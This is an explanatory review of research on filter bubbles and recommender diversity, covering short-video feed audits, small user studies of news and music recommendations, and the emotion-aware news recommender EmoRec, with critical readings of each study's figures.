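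Like the averages in Google's tests, these figures cannot show whether any one person's feed became more varied, since extra games videos add variety only for someone who seldom got them. The categories that gained were mostly entertainment, while news, books and music declined. People also played more of what the system recommended. These changes suggest that the feed matched people's tastes better.

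The result is encouraging for serendipity because a single unexpected clip may be enough to reveal an interest that ordinary browsing would never have shown. Companies such as Google use planned exploration in the hope of finding such interests. But the system can also use what it learns to hold people's attention for longer, even when the clip was meant to send them to bed. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to look for hidden tastes, but warn that doing so would complicate their use for well-being.

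### Random recommendations and the chance of escape

A recommender may learn something from one unplanned item, but *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* found in a simulation that mixing in random items was not an easy way to loosen a filter bubble. It measures a bubble's severity by how little people's feeds change when they try to broaden them.

The team used a language model to play 200 users, with tastes drawn from real records of films or books. In one run, the instructions told these users to seek out items that did not match their tastes. In the other, the same users relied heavily on the recommender. Each run lasted eight rounds, with retraining between rounds. The score for each round is a ratio, which the team then averaged over the rounds:

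escape potential = categories shown to the explorers ÷ categories shown to the followers

A score of 1.2 means that the explorers were offered a fifth more categories. A score near 1 means that exploring made little difference.

The team then replaced between 10% and 90% of the films in each list from two recommenders with random ones. The score fell slightly at first, was lowest when about 30% of the list was random, and did not return to its starting point until about 70%. The team concluded that mild randomness is ineffective and may even reinforce the bubble.

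Part of that dip may come from how the score is calculated. If the explorers see 12 categories and the followers 10, the score is 1.2. If random films add two new categories to both groups' lists, the score drops to 14 ÷ 12, or 1.17, although both groups now see more variety. The score also seems to mix the system's response with the amount of browsing. A recommender that picks films at random ignores what users do, so it should give explorers and followers equally varied lists and score 1. It scored 1.35, higher than the most accurate system tested, probably because the team also made the explorers more active, so they looked through more pages.

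Even if this finding is correct, it is compatible with the results of the sleep campaign. The reminders featured well-known people, some with over 10 million followers, so many viewers probably enjoyed them. Users usually have no interest in a randomly chosen film, and a recommender learns little from films that people skip. The outcomes also differ. Luo and colleagues measured time spent, and a 0.4% shift in the feed's mix would barely change a count of categories. An item can therefore increase the time people spend on a service without making it easier for them to leave a filter bubble.

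### How much short-video feeds narrow

Records from real users show that feeds narrow, but not steadily or on every measure. *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) followed about 570,000 people who joined the Chinese platform Kuaishou on 1 January 2021. The variety of videos in their feeds grew for two months and then mostly declined over the rest of the year. People watched a narrower range than the feed offered them. Viewing was not noticeably narrower among those for whom the recommender predicted best (correlation −0.05), which counts against the idea that accurate personalisation must produce a bubble. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what caused the decline.

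The answer also depends on how finely a study sorts videos. Kuaishou labels a panda video, from broad to narrow, as "Animals", "Wild animals" and "Panda". In *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) used a similar three-level scheme to study a year of viewing by 400,000 new users of a leading Chinese platform. They measured coverage, the share of categories at a given level that a person saw.

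| Level | Number of categories | Typical coverage | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 58 | About 20% | Clear narrowing |
| Middle | 326 | Under 10% | No narrowing |
| Fine | 512 | Under 10% | Very little narrowing |

Someone might start the year watching videos about games, films and music, and end it watching mostly videos about games, but covering more kinds of game. A study that counted only broad categories would find a filter bubble, while one that counted kinds of game would find growing variety.

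*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* cites this work as showing that the bubble gets stronger as the categories get finer. That is true of coverage at any one time but not of how coverage changes over time. Low coverage at the finer levels is also partly unavoidable, since a person who watches 100 videos in a week could see every broad category but at most a fifth of the fine ones. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) found narrowing in news recommenders at both levels it tested, but less at the finer one.

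Sukiennik and colleagues also counted users as being in a bubble if they saw fewer categories than the median user. By that definition, close to half of all users are in a bubble whatever the feed does, so the count can't show whether feeds in general are narrowing. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) used the same kind of threshold over seven days. The share in a bubble stayed stable among active users but rose among people who watched fewer than three videos a day and so had little chance to cover many categories.

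### Getting out of a narrow feed

Two recent audits tested whether users can escape a filter bubble on live services. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to imitate two real viewers and ran them on new accounts. Over 800 videos on the video site Bilibili, the number of categories per 50 videos fell by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other. The team then reversed each agent's behaviour, so that it lingered on videos it would have skipped, and compared the mix of categories before and after. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different mix), the change was 0.34 and 0.27 on Bilibili, and 0.29 and 0.11 on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Two viewers are too few to rank the platforms, and no agent kept its original behaviour as a control, so it is unclear how much the mix would have changed anyway.

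In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) solved that second problem on TikTok by copying accounts. They created accounts that searched for one topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then watched every video on that topic in the feed and skipped the rest. Within 200 videos, cooking made up 44.5% of one feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5%, compared with 1.5%.

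The team then gave copies of these accounts identical histories but had them behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them and under 5% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". That option is hard to find because users have to press and hold a video or open the share menu. In 11 of 15 runs, copies that had skipped a topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again soon got significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping. This happened less often for copies that had used "Not Interested".

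The accounts behaved more consistently than any person would, and someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want the feed to bring them back. This is less welcome to someone trying to give up betting videos, although betting came back in only two of the five runs after skipping, compared with all five for cooking.

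## Small user studies of unfamiliar news and music

Unlike the software accounts in the TikTok and Bilibili audits, which watched whatever they were instructed to, people can scroll past an unfamiliar item, or open it and dislike it. Four small experiments recorded how people react to unfamiliar news and music. Readers with a repetitive news feed often used a box that hid a random article, though hidden articles suited people less than ones they could see. Readers whose feed was mostly unfamiliar seemed to click less. Sliders for adjusting a political feed made it less extreme for many people but no more varied. When music listeners swapped songs with an AI partner, only a partner with tastes close to their own did measurably better than one with no tastes.

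### Hidden articles in a repetitive feed

In *Surprise me!*, Lin, Trilling and colleagues (2025) tested a news app in the Netherlands that showed nine articles at a time and hid the middle one, always chosen at random, in a "surprise box". The other eight articles were also random for 61 people, while 57 people got eight that were worded like articles they had clicked before. Participants used the app on at least five days between November 2023 and January 2024, and earned a €10 voucher by logging in, rating and sharing articles.

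The box's share of clicks was 11 percentage points higher in the personalised group than in the random one. The average across everyone was 14%, which implies about 20% with the personalised feed and 9% with the random one. An even spread of clicks over the nine places would have given the box 11%, so it attracted no extra clicks in the varied feed but got nearly twice its even share in the personalised feed, where the other articles were alike. Almost everyone in the personalised group complained about the lack of variety. One called the feed "a bit monotonous" and another said it had too many weather articles. Lin and colleagues conclude that readers actively look for variety when an interface makes it easy to find.

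Box share can rise without a reader opening more unfamiliar news, so the result may support only a weaker conclusion. Someone who opens ten boxes among 110 clicks has a box share of 9%. If a dull feed cuts her clicks to 50 and she still opens ten boxes, her share is 20%. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their personalised feed was harsher than most real ones, because it used similarity alone. News sites usually mix in popular stories and editors' choices.

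Readers often liked the articles in the box less than the visible ones. In the random group, where hidden and visible articles came from the same pool, people rated hidden ones about 0.6 points lower for relevance on a scale from 0 to 5, and nearly half a point lower for how much they counted as news. Lin and colleagues suggest that hiding an article may change how people see it. A simpler explanation is that readers picked the visible articles by their headlines but had to take whatever was in the box. A larger experiment with 1,064 users of a book app had a similar result. Alves found that steering readers towards genres outside their usual ones led them to add more such books to their reading lists, but could also make the recommendations seem less relevant and lower their intention to use the app again.

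Many people left the Dutch experiment early. Of the 257 who signed up, 225 clicked and rated at least one article and were not caught cheating. Lin and colleagues had planned to analyse only people who used the app for at least seven days, but too few did, so they lowered the minimum to five and kept 118. Similar numbers of people dropped out of each feed. Of those who left, 68% were right-wing, compared with 44% of those who stayed, so the result may not apply equally well to all readers.

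### A feed of mostly unfamiliar articles

Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same?*, changed the mix of the whole feed. They recruited 200 people online, who first browsed up to 30 recent articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and had to save at least five. Forty-eight hours later, 166 of them returned to a new feed based on what they had saved. Each new article got a score:

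score = 0.6 × similarity to the saved articles + 0.4 × freshness

Articles that scored 0.5 or more counted as familiar, and those that scored 0.4 or less counted as novel. For 81 people, 70% of the feed was familiar and 30% novel. For the other 85, the proportions were reversed. "Familiar" was a loose label. The system used only articles from the previous 24 hours, and if freshness runs from 0 to 1, a brand-new article needs a similarity of only about 0.17 to count as familiar.

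People with the mostly familiar feed still said they were familiar with more of the articles, 71.5% on average against 36.5% in the other group. But the groups rated the diversity of their feeds almost identically, at 3.80 and 3.82 out of 5. The difference between the two diversity formulas helps explain why. Novel articles raise user-centric diversity, the distance between a feed and what the person chose before. The questions asked whether the articles differed in topic and how diverse the list was, which is closer to intra-list diversity, and novel articles don't necessarily raise that.

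| Average clicks per person | First sitting | Second sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly familiar feed | 5.85 | 5.51 |
| Mostly unfamiliar feed | 5.75 | 4.06 |

Clicks fell in the second sitting, by 0.34 with the mostly familiar feed and by 1.69 with the mostly unfamiliar one. The paper reports the difference between the two falls as not significant (p = .045), although it is significant at the .05 threshold the paper uses elsewhere.

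The result is weak evidence either way. The rule about saving five articles probably pushed nearly everyone to five or six clicks in the first sitting. The paper mentions no such rule for the second, so clicks may have fallen partly because the requirement ended. In the second sitting, the standard deviations (5.78 and 4.20) were larger than the averages, so a few people clicked a great deal and could have moved the result on their own. Comparing only the second sittings avoids the problem with the first and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, gives a p-value of about .07.

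Satisfaction was 4.15 with the mostly familiar feed and 4.34 with the mostly unfamiliar one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Kasangu and colleagues suggest that extra similarity brings no benefit once articles are relevant enough. However, the satisfaction questions covered only the articles people had chosen, so someone who found two good articles could report the same satisfaction as someone who found six.

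*Beyond Centralization* (2026), a 53-day trial of a recommender with an optional variety setting, also found that people clicked on slightly fewer of the more varied recommendations (62.07%) than of the standard ones (65.37%). Users switched the setting on themselves, so the two figures may come from different people or different moods.

### Variety on offer and variety read

Users can click on a narrow range of articles even when a service recommends a wide one. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of records from a working news app with 1,583 user profiles. The most common category made up 37% of the recommended articles but 69% of the clicked ones.

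Much of that gap arises because people clicked far fewer articles than the app recommended, and someone who opens three articles cannot cover ten categories. To correct for this, Park drew random samples of each person's recommendations, equal in number to that person's clicks. Among people with at least ten clicks, the gap in category entropy then almost disappeared. But among the 251 people with the fullest records, the top category's share was still about 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in the matched samples.

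People also reached little of their news through recommendations. On days with a recommendation list to compare, only 11% of clicks went to an article on it. Almost two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections, so a more varied list would have had little effect on what people read. The records show which lists the app generated but not what appeared on the screen, so Park could not tell whether people ignored unfamiliar articles or never scrolled down to them.

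### Sliders for political news

Readers might broaden a feed themselves if they could see how the system had classified them. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 102 Americans in late 2021. Participants answered questions about eleven issues, such as abortion and taxes, then voted 30 political articles up or down, which took about an hour. The system learned from each vote. Half the participants also had a page that showed which topics and political leanings the system was favouring, with sliders to change both.

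The team used ratings from the website AllSides, which placed each article on a scale from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative), and examined the system's 200 top-ranked articles for each person. Extremeness is the average distance of the ratings from zero. Diversity is the entropy of the five ratings, scaled so that an even mix scores 1. Either measure can change without the other, as four invented feeds illustrate.

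| Feed of ten articles | Extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Two with each rating | 1.2 | 1 |
| Five at −1 and five at +1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Ten at −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ten at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving every slider from the far left to the centre replaces the third feed with the fourth, which is milder but just as uniform. For a reader who starts with the even mix, the same change removes all the variety.

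Average extremeness fell by 0.20 with the sliders and by 0.08 without them. Sliders lowered extremeness by about 0.4 for people whose feeds began with moderate or high extremeness, but feeds that began mild became slightly more extreme. Each of these subgroups had only about 17 people with sliders and 17 without, and none of the differences between them passed the stricter threshold the team set to account for running several tests.

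Liu and colleagues write that the move to the centre came at the expense of political diversity. But diversity fell by almost as much without the sliders (0.16) as with them (0.17), so the voting, which both groups did, is a likelier cause. Among people who started with moderate diversity, those with sliders lost less of it.

Awareness rose mainly through a chart rather than the sliders. After the session, both groups agreed that they had seen diverse political views, and the people with sliders agreed at least as strongly as the others. The team then showed the group without sliders a chart of the political leanings of the articles they had seen, and their agreement dropped substantially. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less.

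Moeller, Löecherbach and colleagues gave people settings for a news recommender in an experiment with 248 participants. The participants felt more in control but no more satisfied, and they made little use of the settings. The experiment can't show whether people would look for such controls, because the slider page opened automatically after every five articles. Instagram extended a comparable feature, Your Algorithm, to its main feed in June 2026. It lets people choose topics based on their activity in the app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*), but it does not let them ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

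People may also know that their feed has become repetitive without knowing what to ask for. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) gave 14 people a chat tool that waited for a request, and half did not open it within five minutes. Four of those seven later said they had not known what to say. Another 14 people used a version that started the chat by describing their feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offering options to click. They browsed 7.4 categories of posts on average, compared with 4.1 for the group whose tool waited. Part of that increase was automatic, because the program replaced at least a fifth of the feed at each refresh once someone had picked an option.

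### An AI partner with its own taste

A person who does open an unfamiliar song may not see what others like in it. *Beyond Serendipity* (Moribe and Ushiama, 2026) describes Peer Recommendation, a system that tries to help with this through conversation. A language model writes a profile of the listener from playlists and basic details, then invents a partner with its own musical tastes. The listener and partner suggest songs to each other in a chat, give reasons, and add a song to a shared playlist only if both approve.

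Fourteen people each talked with three partners. One shared their core musical values but differed in neighbouring areas. Another had a different musical background, with some connection to theirs through features such as rhythm or timbre. The third was an ordinary AI assistant with no profile. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had expanded their interests and how valuable it had been.

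| Partner | Expanded interests | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Close tastes | 5.21 | 5.62 |
| Distant tastes | 4.64 | 4.75 |
| No tastes of its own | 4.43 | 4.55 |

Only the partner with close tastes scored significantly higher than the ordinary assistant. The p-value for expanded interests was .044 in a one-sided test, which detects a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about .09. There is stronger evidence for the difference in value (p = .006).

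The distant partner's average was low, but participants were split. One participant gave the close, distant and ordinary partners 5, 7 and 1, and another gave them 2, 6 and 2. If these are ratings of expanded interests, as seems likely, these two together rated the distant partner ten points higher than the ordinary assistant. Its lead across all fourteen people was only three points, so the other twelve must have put it seven points behind. Moribe and Ushiama found that some people wanted a partner who would disagree with them and criticised the assistant for accepting everything they suggested. Others valued feeling understood and found the distant partner tiring. The researchers suggest letting listeners set the distance.

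Every participant talked to a partner in all three versions, so the experiment can't show that talking about unfamiliar songs works better than listing them. It also did not measure whether anyone played the songs again. The partner that did best stayed near the listener's existing taste, so it may have deepened that taste more than broadened it.

### What small and short studies miss

A person may not see an unfamiliar item, may see it but not open it, or may open it and not like it. Success at one stage did not guarantee success at the next. The surprise box got people to open random articles, but they then found those articles less relevant. Liu and colleagues changed what the system offered without changing how diverse people thought it was. Moribe and Ushiama raised people's sense of discovery in a single conversation, which does not show that they developed a lasting interest.

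The teams also measured liking in different ways, from a single question about expanded interests to ratings of individual articles. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have few tested questionnaires for such experiences. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) offers one, based on the three qualities of serendipity that Binst and colleagues identified in their interviews.

Sample size limits what each of the four studies could detect. The last column of this table gives a standard rule-of-thumb estimate of the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that a study of each size would usually detect.

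| Study | People analysed | Time with the system | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 118 | At least five days | About 0.5 |
| Kasangu and colleagues | 166 | Two sittings, 48 hours apart | About 0.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 102 | One hour | About 0.6 |
| Moribe and Ushiama | 14, each trying all versions | One chat per partner | About 0.8 |

X's algorithm shifted political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. A study would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to detect an effect that small. Kasangu and colleagues found no change in people's interest in any of twelve news topics, but they could not rule out a shift of the size that real feeds may cause, and 48 hours is little time for such a shift to develop.

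Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, played people 40 pieces of music 28 times each over about four weeks. Ratings rose steadily with repetition for both simple and complex pieces. A listener's first reaction may therefore underestimate how much they would come to like an unfamiliar song, and a recommender that drops songs after one lukewarm reaction could miss some they would grow to like.

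Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, followed 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal for twelve weeks. None of them knew or liked electronic music particularly well. After four weeks without recommendations, they listened to an electronic music mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard high-diversity mixes and the other heard low-diversity mixes. The researchers questioned them again four weeks after the last mix. They found that diverse recommendations could make people more open to the genre and more curious about it, and could weaken their stereotypes about it. Because both groups heard electronic music, the comparison tests the effect of more varied mixes, but not whether people would have warmed to the genre without hearing any mixes.

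## EmoRec: matching news to a reader's emotional history

A news feed can cover many subjects and still keep the same emotional tone. EmoRec, a news recommender from TU Wien in Vienna, favours articles whose tone resembles that of articles the reader has already opened. In tests on old click records, emotional signals improved EmoRec's predictions of what people would click but usually made its recommendations a few per cent less varied. Sertkan and Neidhardt (2023), in *On the Effect of Incorporating Expressed Emotions in News Articles on Diversity*, warn that this could grow into a self-reinforcing "emotion chamber". These tests had no live readers, so they could not show whether that happens. An audit of YouTube found that simulated viewers who kept picking angry videos got many more of them, but mostly because of the video they were watching at the time.

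### Where the emotional signal comes from

The emotion an article expresses in its wording can differ from the emotion readers perceive in it and the emotion it induces in them. A dry report of a politician's blunder expresses very little emotion, but one reader may think it is sneering, a supporter may feel angry and an opponent may be amused. Sertkan and Neidhardt warn that emotion-aware recommenders tend to confuse the three.

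Software usually identifies the emotion expressed in an article by analysing its text. In *Leveraging Emotion Features in News Recommendations*, Babanejad, Agrawal and colleagues describe an earlier, unrelated model also called EmoRec, which counts words found in emotion dictionaries, interjections such as "oh", words in capitals and repeated exclamation marks. To learn what a reader feels, a site can ask for a rating or a click on a button. Cameras, voice recordings and heart or brain sensors can pick up signs of emotion, but attaching sensors to readers is impractical for a news site.

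Developers also have to choose how to classify emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik's list adds trust and anticipation. Other psychologists place each feeling on scales such as pleasant to unpleasant and calm to excited, so software can calculate how far apart two feelings are. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) separates emotions, which are brief reactions to something specific, from moods, which last longer, and attitudes, which are stable likes and dislikes. A reading history full of sad stories may reflect only a stable taste for them. Some systems instead try to match a reader's present mood, and others choose films that evoke different emotions.

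The signal's level of detail can affect how useful it is. Among the 19 kinds of information that Babanejad and colleagues gave their model, scores for Plutchik's eight emotions ranked second in usefulness, and a plain positive, negative or neutral label ranked last. Sertkan and Neidhardt found that a broad taxonomy worked better than a very detailed one.

### Asking readers how they felt

The Emotion Aware Recommender System (EARS), launched on Polish news sites and described in 2018, asked readers to report their reactions in a box under each article. The box offered eight options: amused, angry, indifferent, informed, inspired, sad, scared and surprised. Over six months, the developers recorded more than 13 million page views by 2.7 million users, but only about 160,000 reactions to 85,000 articles, or roughly one reaction for every 80 views. Three-quarters of the people who reacted did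 so only once.

The developers placed each reaction on scales of pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). They then tested several ways of using the reactions for two weeks on the live news site epoznan.pl. One method found people who had reacted to articles in similar ways and recommended what those people had read or reacted to. Its lists drew about 21% fewer clicks than a random pick from the twelve most popular articles.

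Another method combined ordinary collaborative filtering with a preference for articles that had left readers in general feeling good. Among people with short reading histories, 2.7% of its lists led to a click, compared with 2.2% of lists of popular articles, an increase of 26%. The difference (p = .0004) would remain significant after correcting for the 36 versions the developers tried.

The method that worked therefore moved everyone towards pleasant articles, whatever they had felt before, rather than matching emotions. This could make readers' feeds more alike in tone, though the test did not measure variety. The test also does not prove that matching reactions is a bad idea, because the developers had so few reactions to work with. EmoRec avoids that shortage by scoring each article's emotion from its text before anyone reads it.

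### How EmoRec scores an article

*Exploring Expressed Emotions for Neural News Recommendation* (Sertkan and Neidhardt, 2022) introduced a four-part model that keeps an article's meaning separate from its emotion.

The text encoder turns a title or an abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It starts with numbers for each word and adjusts them based on the other words, so that "strike" in "bus strike" ends up different from "strike" in "air strike". It then takes a weighted average of the words, giving more weight to those that matter most for predicting clicks.

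The news encoder combines the results for the title and the abstract. It also builds an emotional description of the article. Classifiers based on the language model BERT score the emotions in the title and the abstract, and the system adds the usual emotions of the article's category (such as sport) and subcategory (such as football). Learned weights merge these four sets of scores into one.

The developers trained three versions with different taxonomies. The sentiment version uses four scores: positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. The Ekman version uses the six basic emotions and neutral. The GoEmotions version uses 28 scores, with separate ones for annoyance, disapproval and anger, which Ekman's list would group together.

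The user encoder does for a reader what the news encoder does for an article. From the articles the reader has opened, it makes one profile of meaning and another of emotion. The scorer then compares both profiles with a new article:

score = (meaning profile · article meaning) + (emotion profile · article emotion)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives a high total when they point the same way. Suppose article A scores 1.0 on meaning and 0.6 on emotion, while article B scores 1.3 and 0.1. B is closer to the reader's subjects, but A ranks higher, with a total of 1.6 to B's 1.4, because its tone is more familiar.

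In training, the model sees an article the reader clicked alongside others from the same visit that the reader did not click. It learns to raise this probability:

P(clicked article) = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the articles compared

If the reader must choose between A and B, EmoRec predicts a 55% chance that they click A. Without the emotional part, it would predict 43%.

### What the offline test found

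Sertkan and Neidhardt used six weeks of records from 50,000 users of MSN News, Microsoft's news site, from October and November 2019. Each record lists the articles that MSN showed a user on one occasion, about 37 on average, and which ones the user clicked. They trained the models on the first five weeks and tested how well the models ranked the articles in each record from the sixth. EmoRec predicted clicks better than every system they compared it with, and the emotions in titles and abstracts helped more than those of the categories.

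The team then measured the intra-list and user-centric diversity of each model's ten highest-ranked articles, for both emotion and subject. The distances run from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. It compared these results with a random order and four other recommenders. NRMS and LSTUR use the text, NAML also uses category labels, and SentiRec is designed to vary sentiment. The emotion figures in this table use the four sentiment scores.

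| Ranking | Emotion: distance from history | Emotion: distance within list | Subject: distance from history | Subject: distance within list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .1604 | .2378 | .5572 | .9225 |
| NRMS | .1607 | .2393 | .5074 | .8984 |
| LSTUR | .1666 | .2516 | .5133 | .8974 |
| NAML | .1695 | .2559 | .5563 | .8367 |
| SentiRec | .1573 | .2341 | .5109 | .8986 |
| EmoRec, sentiment | .1584 | .2366 | .4962 | .8869 |
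| EmoRec, Ekman | .1616 | .2424 | .4997 | .8883 |
| EmoRec, GoEmotions | .1570 | .2350 | .4968 | .8895 |

The GoEmotions version stayed closest to readers' emotional histories. Its score of .1570 is 2.3% below NRMS and 7.4% below NAML. When the team measured the same lists with all 28 emotions, the gaps grew to 4.9% and 9.4%. The Ekman version, by contrast, was slightly more varied on the sentiment scale than both NRMS and a random order. Relative to history, it was 0.6% more varied than NRMS and 0.7% more varied than the random order. Within the list, the differences were 1.3% and 1.9%. This advantage disappeared when the team measured the lists with Ekman's emotions or all 28.

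EmoRec also stayed closer to the subjects readers already followed. NRMS, which has no separate emotional part, offered 9% less variety in subject than the random order. The GoEmotions version was only another 2% below NRMS, so most of the lost variety came from ordinary personalisation.

NRMS and NAML differ from EmoRec in more than their treatment of emotion, so a fairer comparison is with EmoRec after the team removed its emotional part. Including that part usually reduced emotional diversity, though it increased it in the Ekman version. It always brought recommendations closer to readers' past subjects, but by no more than about 2%. In the Ekman and GoEmotions versions, it also made the subjects within a list slightly more varied.

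These differences are statistically significant because the test set is large, but few readers would notice them. The method also kept them small, because every model reordered the same few dozen articles that MSN had already chosen. A live recommender that picked from thousands of articles could favour one tone far more strongly.

The measure of distance from history also has a weakness, because it compares articles with the reader's average. A reader might read equal numbers of grim and cheerful articles, where the grim ones score 0.6 for negative and 0.4 for neutral, and the cheerful ones 0.6 for positive and 0.4 for neutral. A list of ten grim articles would then be 0.19 from the reader's average, a smaller distance than any system in the table achieves, even though the list contains none of the cheerful news that makes up half of what this person reads.

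SentiRec's diversity results can depend heavily on the measuring tool. In training, the system penalises high scores for articles whose sentiment matches the reader's past reading. Sertkan, Althammer and colleagues rebuilt it without the original code or data for *Diversifying Sentiments in News Recommendation* (2022). Using a single sentiment score per article, they found that it varied the tone within a list more than most other systems did, but some ordinary systems' recommendations differed more from readers' histories. The 2023 test, which used emotion classifiers, ranked SentiRec below a random order on both variety within the list and difference from readers' histories.

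### Whether the loss would grow

An emotion chamber would form through repeated use, but the test covered only one round. The reading histories came from people who had used MSN's own recommender, so EmoRec never influenced what anyone read next. If each round of retraining cut emotional diversity by another 2.3%, 37% of it would be gone after twenty rounds, but a one-time loss would hardly matter. Only a test with live readers or a simulated feedback loop could show which is more likely.

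Sertkan and Neidhardt still see an advantage in modelling emotion explicitly. Other neural recommenders can also learn that a reader prefers angry headlines, but they store this preference in hundreds of numbers that also encode the subject. EmoRec has a separate emotional profile, so a news site could show it to the reader. The site could also give the emotional half of the score less weight, or a negative weight to favour a different tone. Changing the weight would not remove the influence of emotion entirely, because the text encoder still processes the emotional words in a headline.

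A site that did this would have to decide how far to steer people. Sertkan and Neidhardt ask what could justify recommending negative news to someone who has read a lot of positive news. Moving the list away from a reader's history pushes them in a particular direction, while varying the list leaves the choice to them. Sertkan and Neidhardt suggest offering varied articles along with information about the reader's habits.

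### Simulated viewers who look for anger

YouTube does adjust its recommendations to what a user watches, and Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, tested how it responds to an emotional preference. They created 560 accounts and started each on a video about news, fitness or gaming, or on a random one. Each account then watched 100 more videos. At each step, it used software to analyse the transcripts of the 20 "Up Next" recommendations and picked the video that best fitted its assigned preference. The preferences were for anger, grievance, language about "us" and "them", negative sentiment and positive sentiment. Some accounts instead looked for transcripts with many uses of the letter "h", a meaningless preference, and others picked at random.

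Recommendations to the anger-seeking accounts contained far more angry words than those to the random pickers. But the anger-seeking accounts were also watching angrier videos, and YouTube bases its suggestions partly on the current video. The team therefore requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in, so that YouTube had no history to use. It also checked what YouTube suggested to each account beside the same set of videos.

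| Type of video | Anger compared with random pickers | Signed in compared with signed out | Anger beside the fixed videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | +138% | −8% | +14% |
| Fitness | +271% | −6% | not reported |
| Gaming | +116% | −9% | +6% (not significant) |
| Random | +90% | −8% | +7% (not significant) |

The signed-out recommendations were angrier than the personalised ones, so most of the rise in the first column must come from following one angry video to the next. The accounts' histories slightly reduced it. Habib and Nithyanand suggest that YouTube may add variety or new material when it personalises. History had some effect, since anger-seekers got 14% more anger beside ordinary news videos, but it had no significant effect on grievance beside the fixed videos.

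Angry words are rare in most videos, so a small increase can be a large percentage. For example, a rise from two to five per thousand words is 150%. Choosing videos by the letter "h" raised the letter's frequency by 20% to 32%, which suggests that any consistent choice will bring up similar videos. Positive sentiment rose significantly for three of the four types of video, by 41% to 49%, so the effect was not limited to negative emotions. Anger rose by the largest percentage for news, fitness and random videos, but grievance rose more than anger for gaming videos (148% against 116%).

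The gap between accounts that sought out angry videos and accounts that picked at random began at about 0.93 on the study's standardised scale. It grew by 0.005 with each video watched, which would bring it to about 1.4 after a hundred. Habib and Nithyanand could not tell whether YouTube was inferring the preference with more confidence or whether watching more videos gave the accounts more chances to find very angry ones.

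The accounts picked the angriest of 20 videos a hundred times in a row, which no real viewer does. They could not like, comment or search, and a transcript misses tone of voice, music and images. YouTube may also have been responding to a video's topic or creator rather than its anger. The audit shows that YouTube will keep recommending angry videos to someone who keeps choosing them, which is partly selective exposure. It gives much weaker evidence that YouTube traps people in an angry profile.

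### Ranking by engagement

A service can also spread angry content without knowing anyone's emotional taste. If it ranks posts by how many reactions they get, and angry people react more, the posts they like will rise for everyone. Suppose 90 of 100 readers click on a measured article and two of them comment, while the other ten click on an angry article and all ten comment. The measured article ranks first by clicks, 90 to 10, but if each comment counts as 20 clicks, the angry article ranks first, 210 to 130.

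*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment on a similar process with news. People with more extreme political views engaged more actively. When the ranking rewarded that engagement, extreme articles became more visible, and people with milder views clicked on them more. Personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. The results had a correlation of 0.97 with the researchers' simulation. However, the study varied how extreme the articles were, not how angry, and it used hard news, which tends to divide people anyway.

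More direct evidence comes from Twitter, where Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm chose more hostile posts than a chronological feed did. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, so reactions can be a poor guide to what people want to see. Sertkan and colleagues note that people click on negative news more often than on positive news, but on the Polish site, favouring pleasant articles brought more clicks. Anger may lead people to comment and share more than it leads them to open another article.

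A service may not need hostile posts to keep people's attention. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a six-month trial with 9,386 desktop users, researchers concluded that "bridging" content, meant to appeal across political divides, can improve some social outcomes without necessarily conflicting with a business based on engagement. The trial did not cover people who use these services only on their phones.

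### Emotion as a sign of a filter bubble

Most tests for filter bubbles count topics. *Examine the filter bubble with a focus on emotion and content* (Kita, Mine and Arakawa, 2025) proposes emotion as a second indicator, because a feed can narrow in tone while its topics stay varied.

The EmoRec test supports measuring the variety of both subjects and emotions, because the two measures can rank the same system differently. NAML's lists had the least varied subjects of any system in the table but the most varied emotions. The GoEmotions version of EmoRec had more varied subjects within its lists than NAML but less varied emotions.

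An emotional indicator needs a baseline, because in the week after an earthquake almost every news feed will be sad, whatever the recommender does. Comparing a personalised feed with a random selection from the same day's news would separate the recommender's effect from that of events. The sadness would suggest a feedback loop only if it also persisted or deepened over repeated rounds of recommendation.

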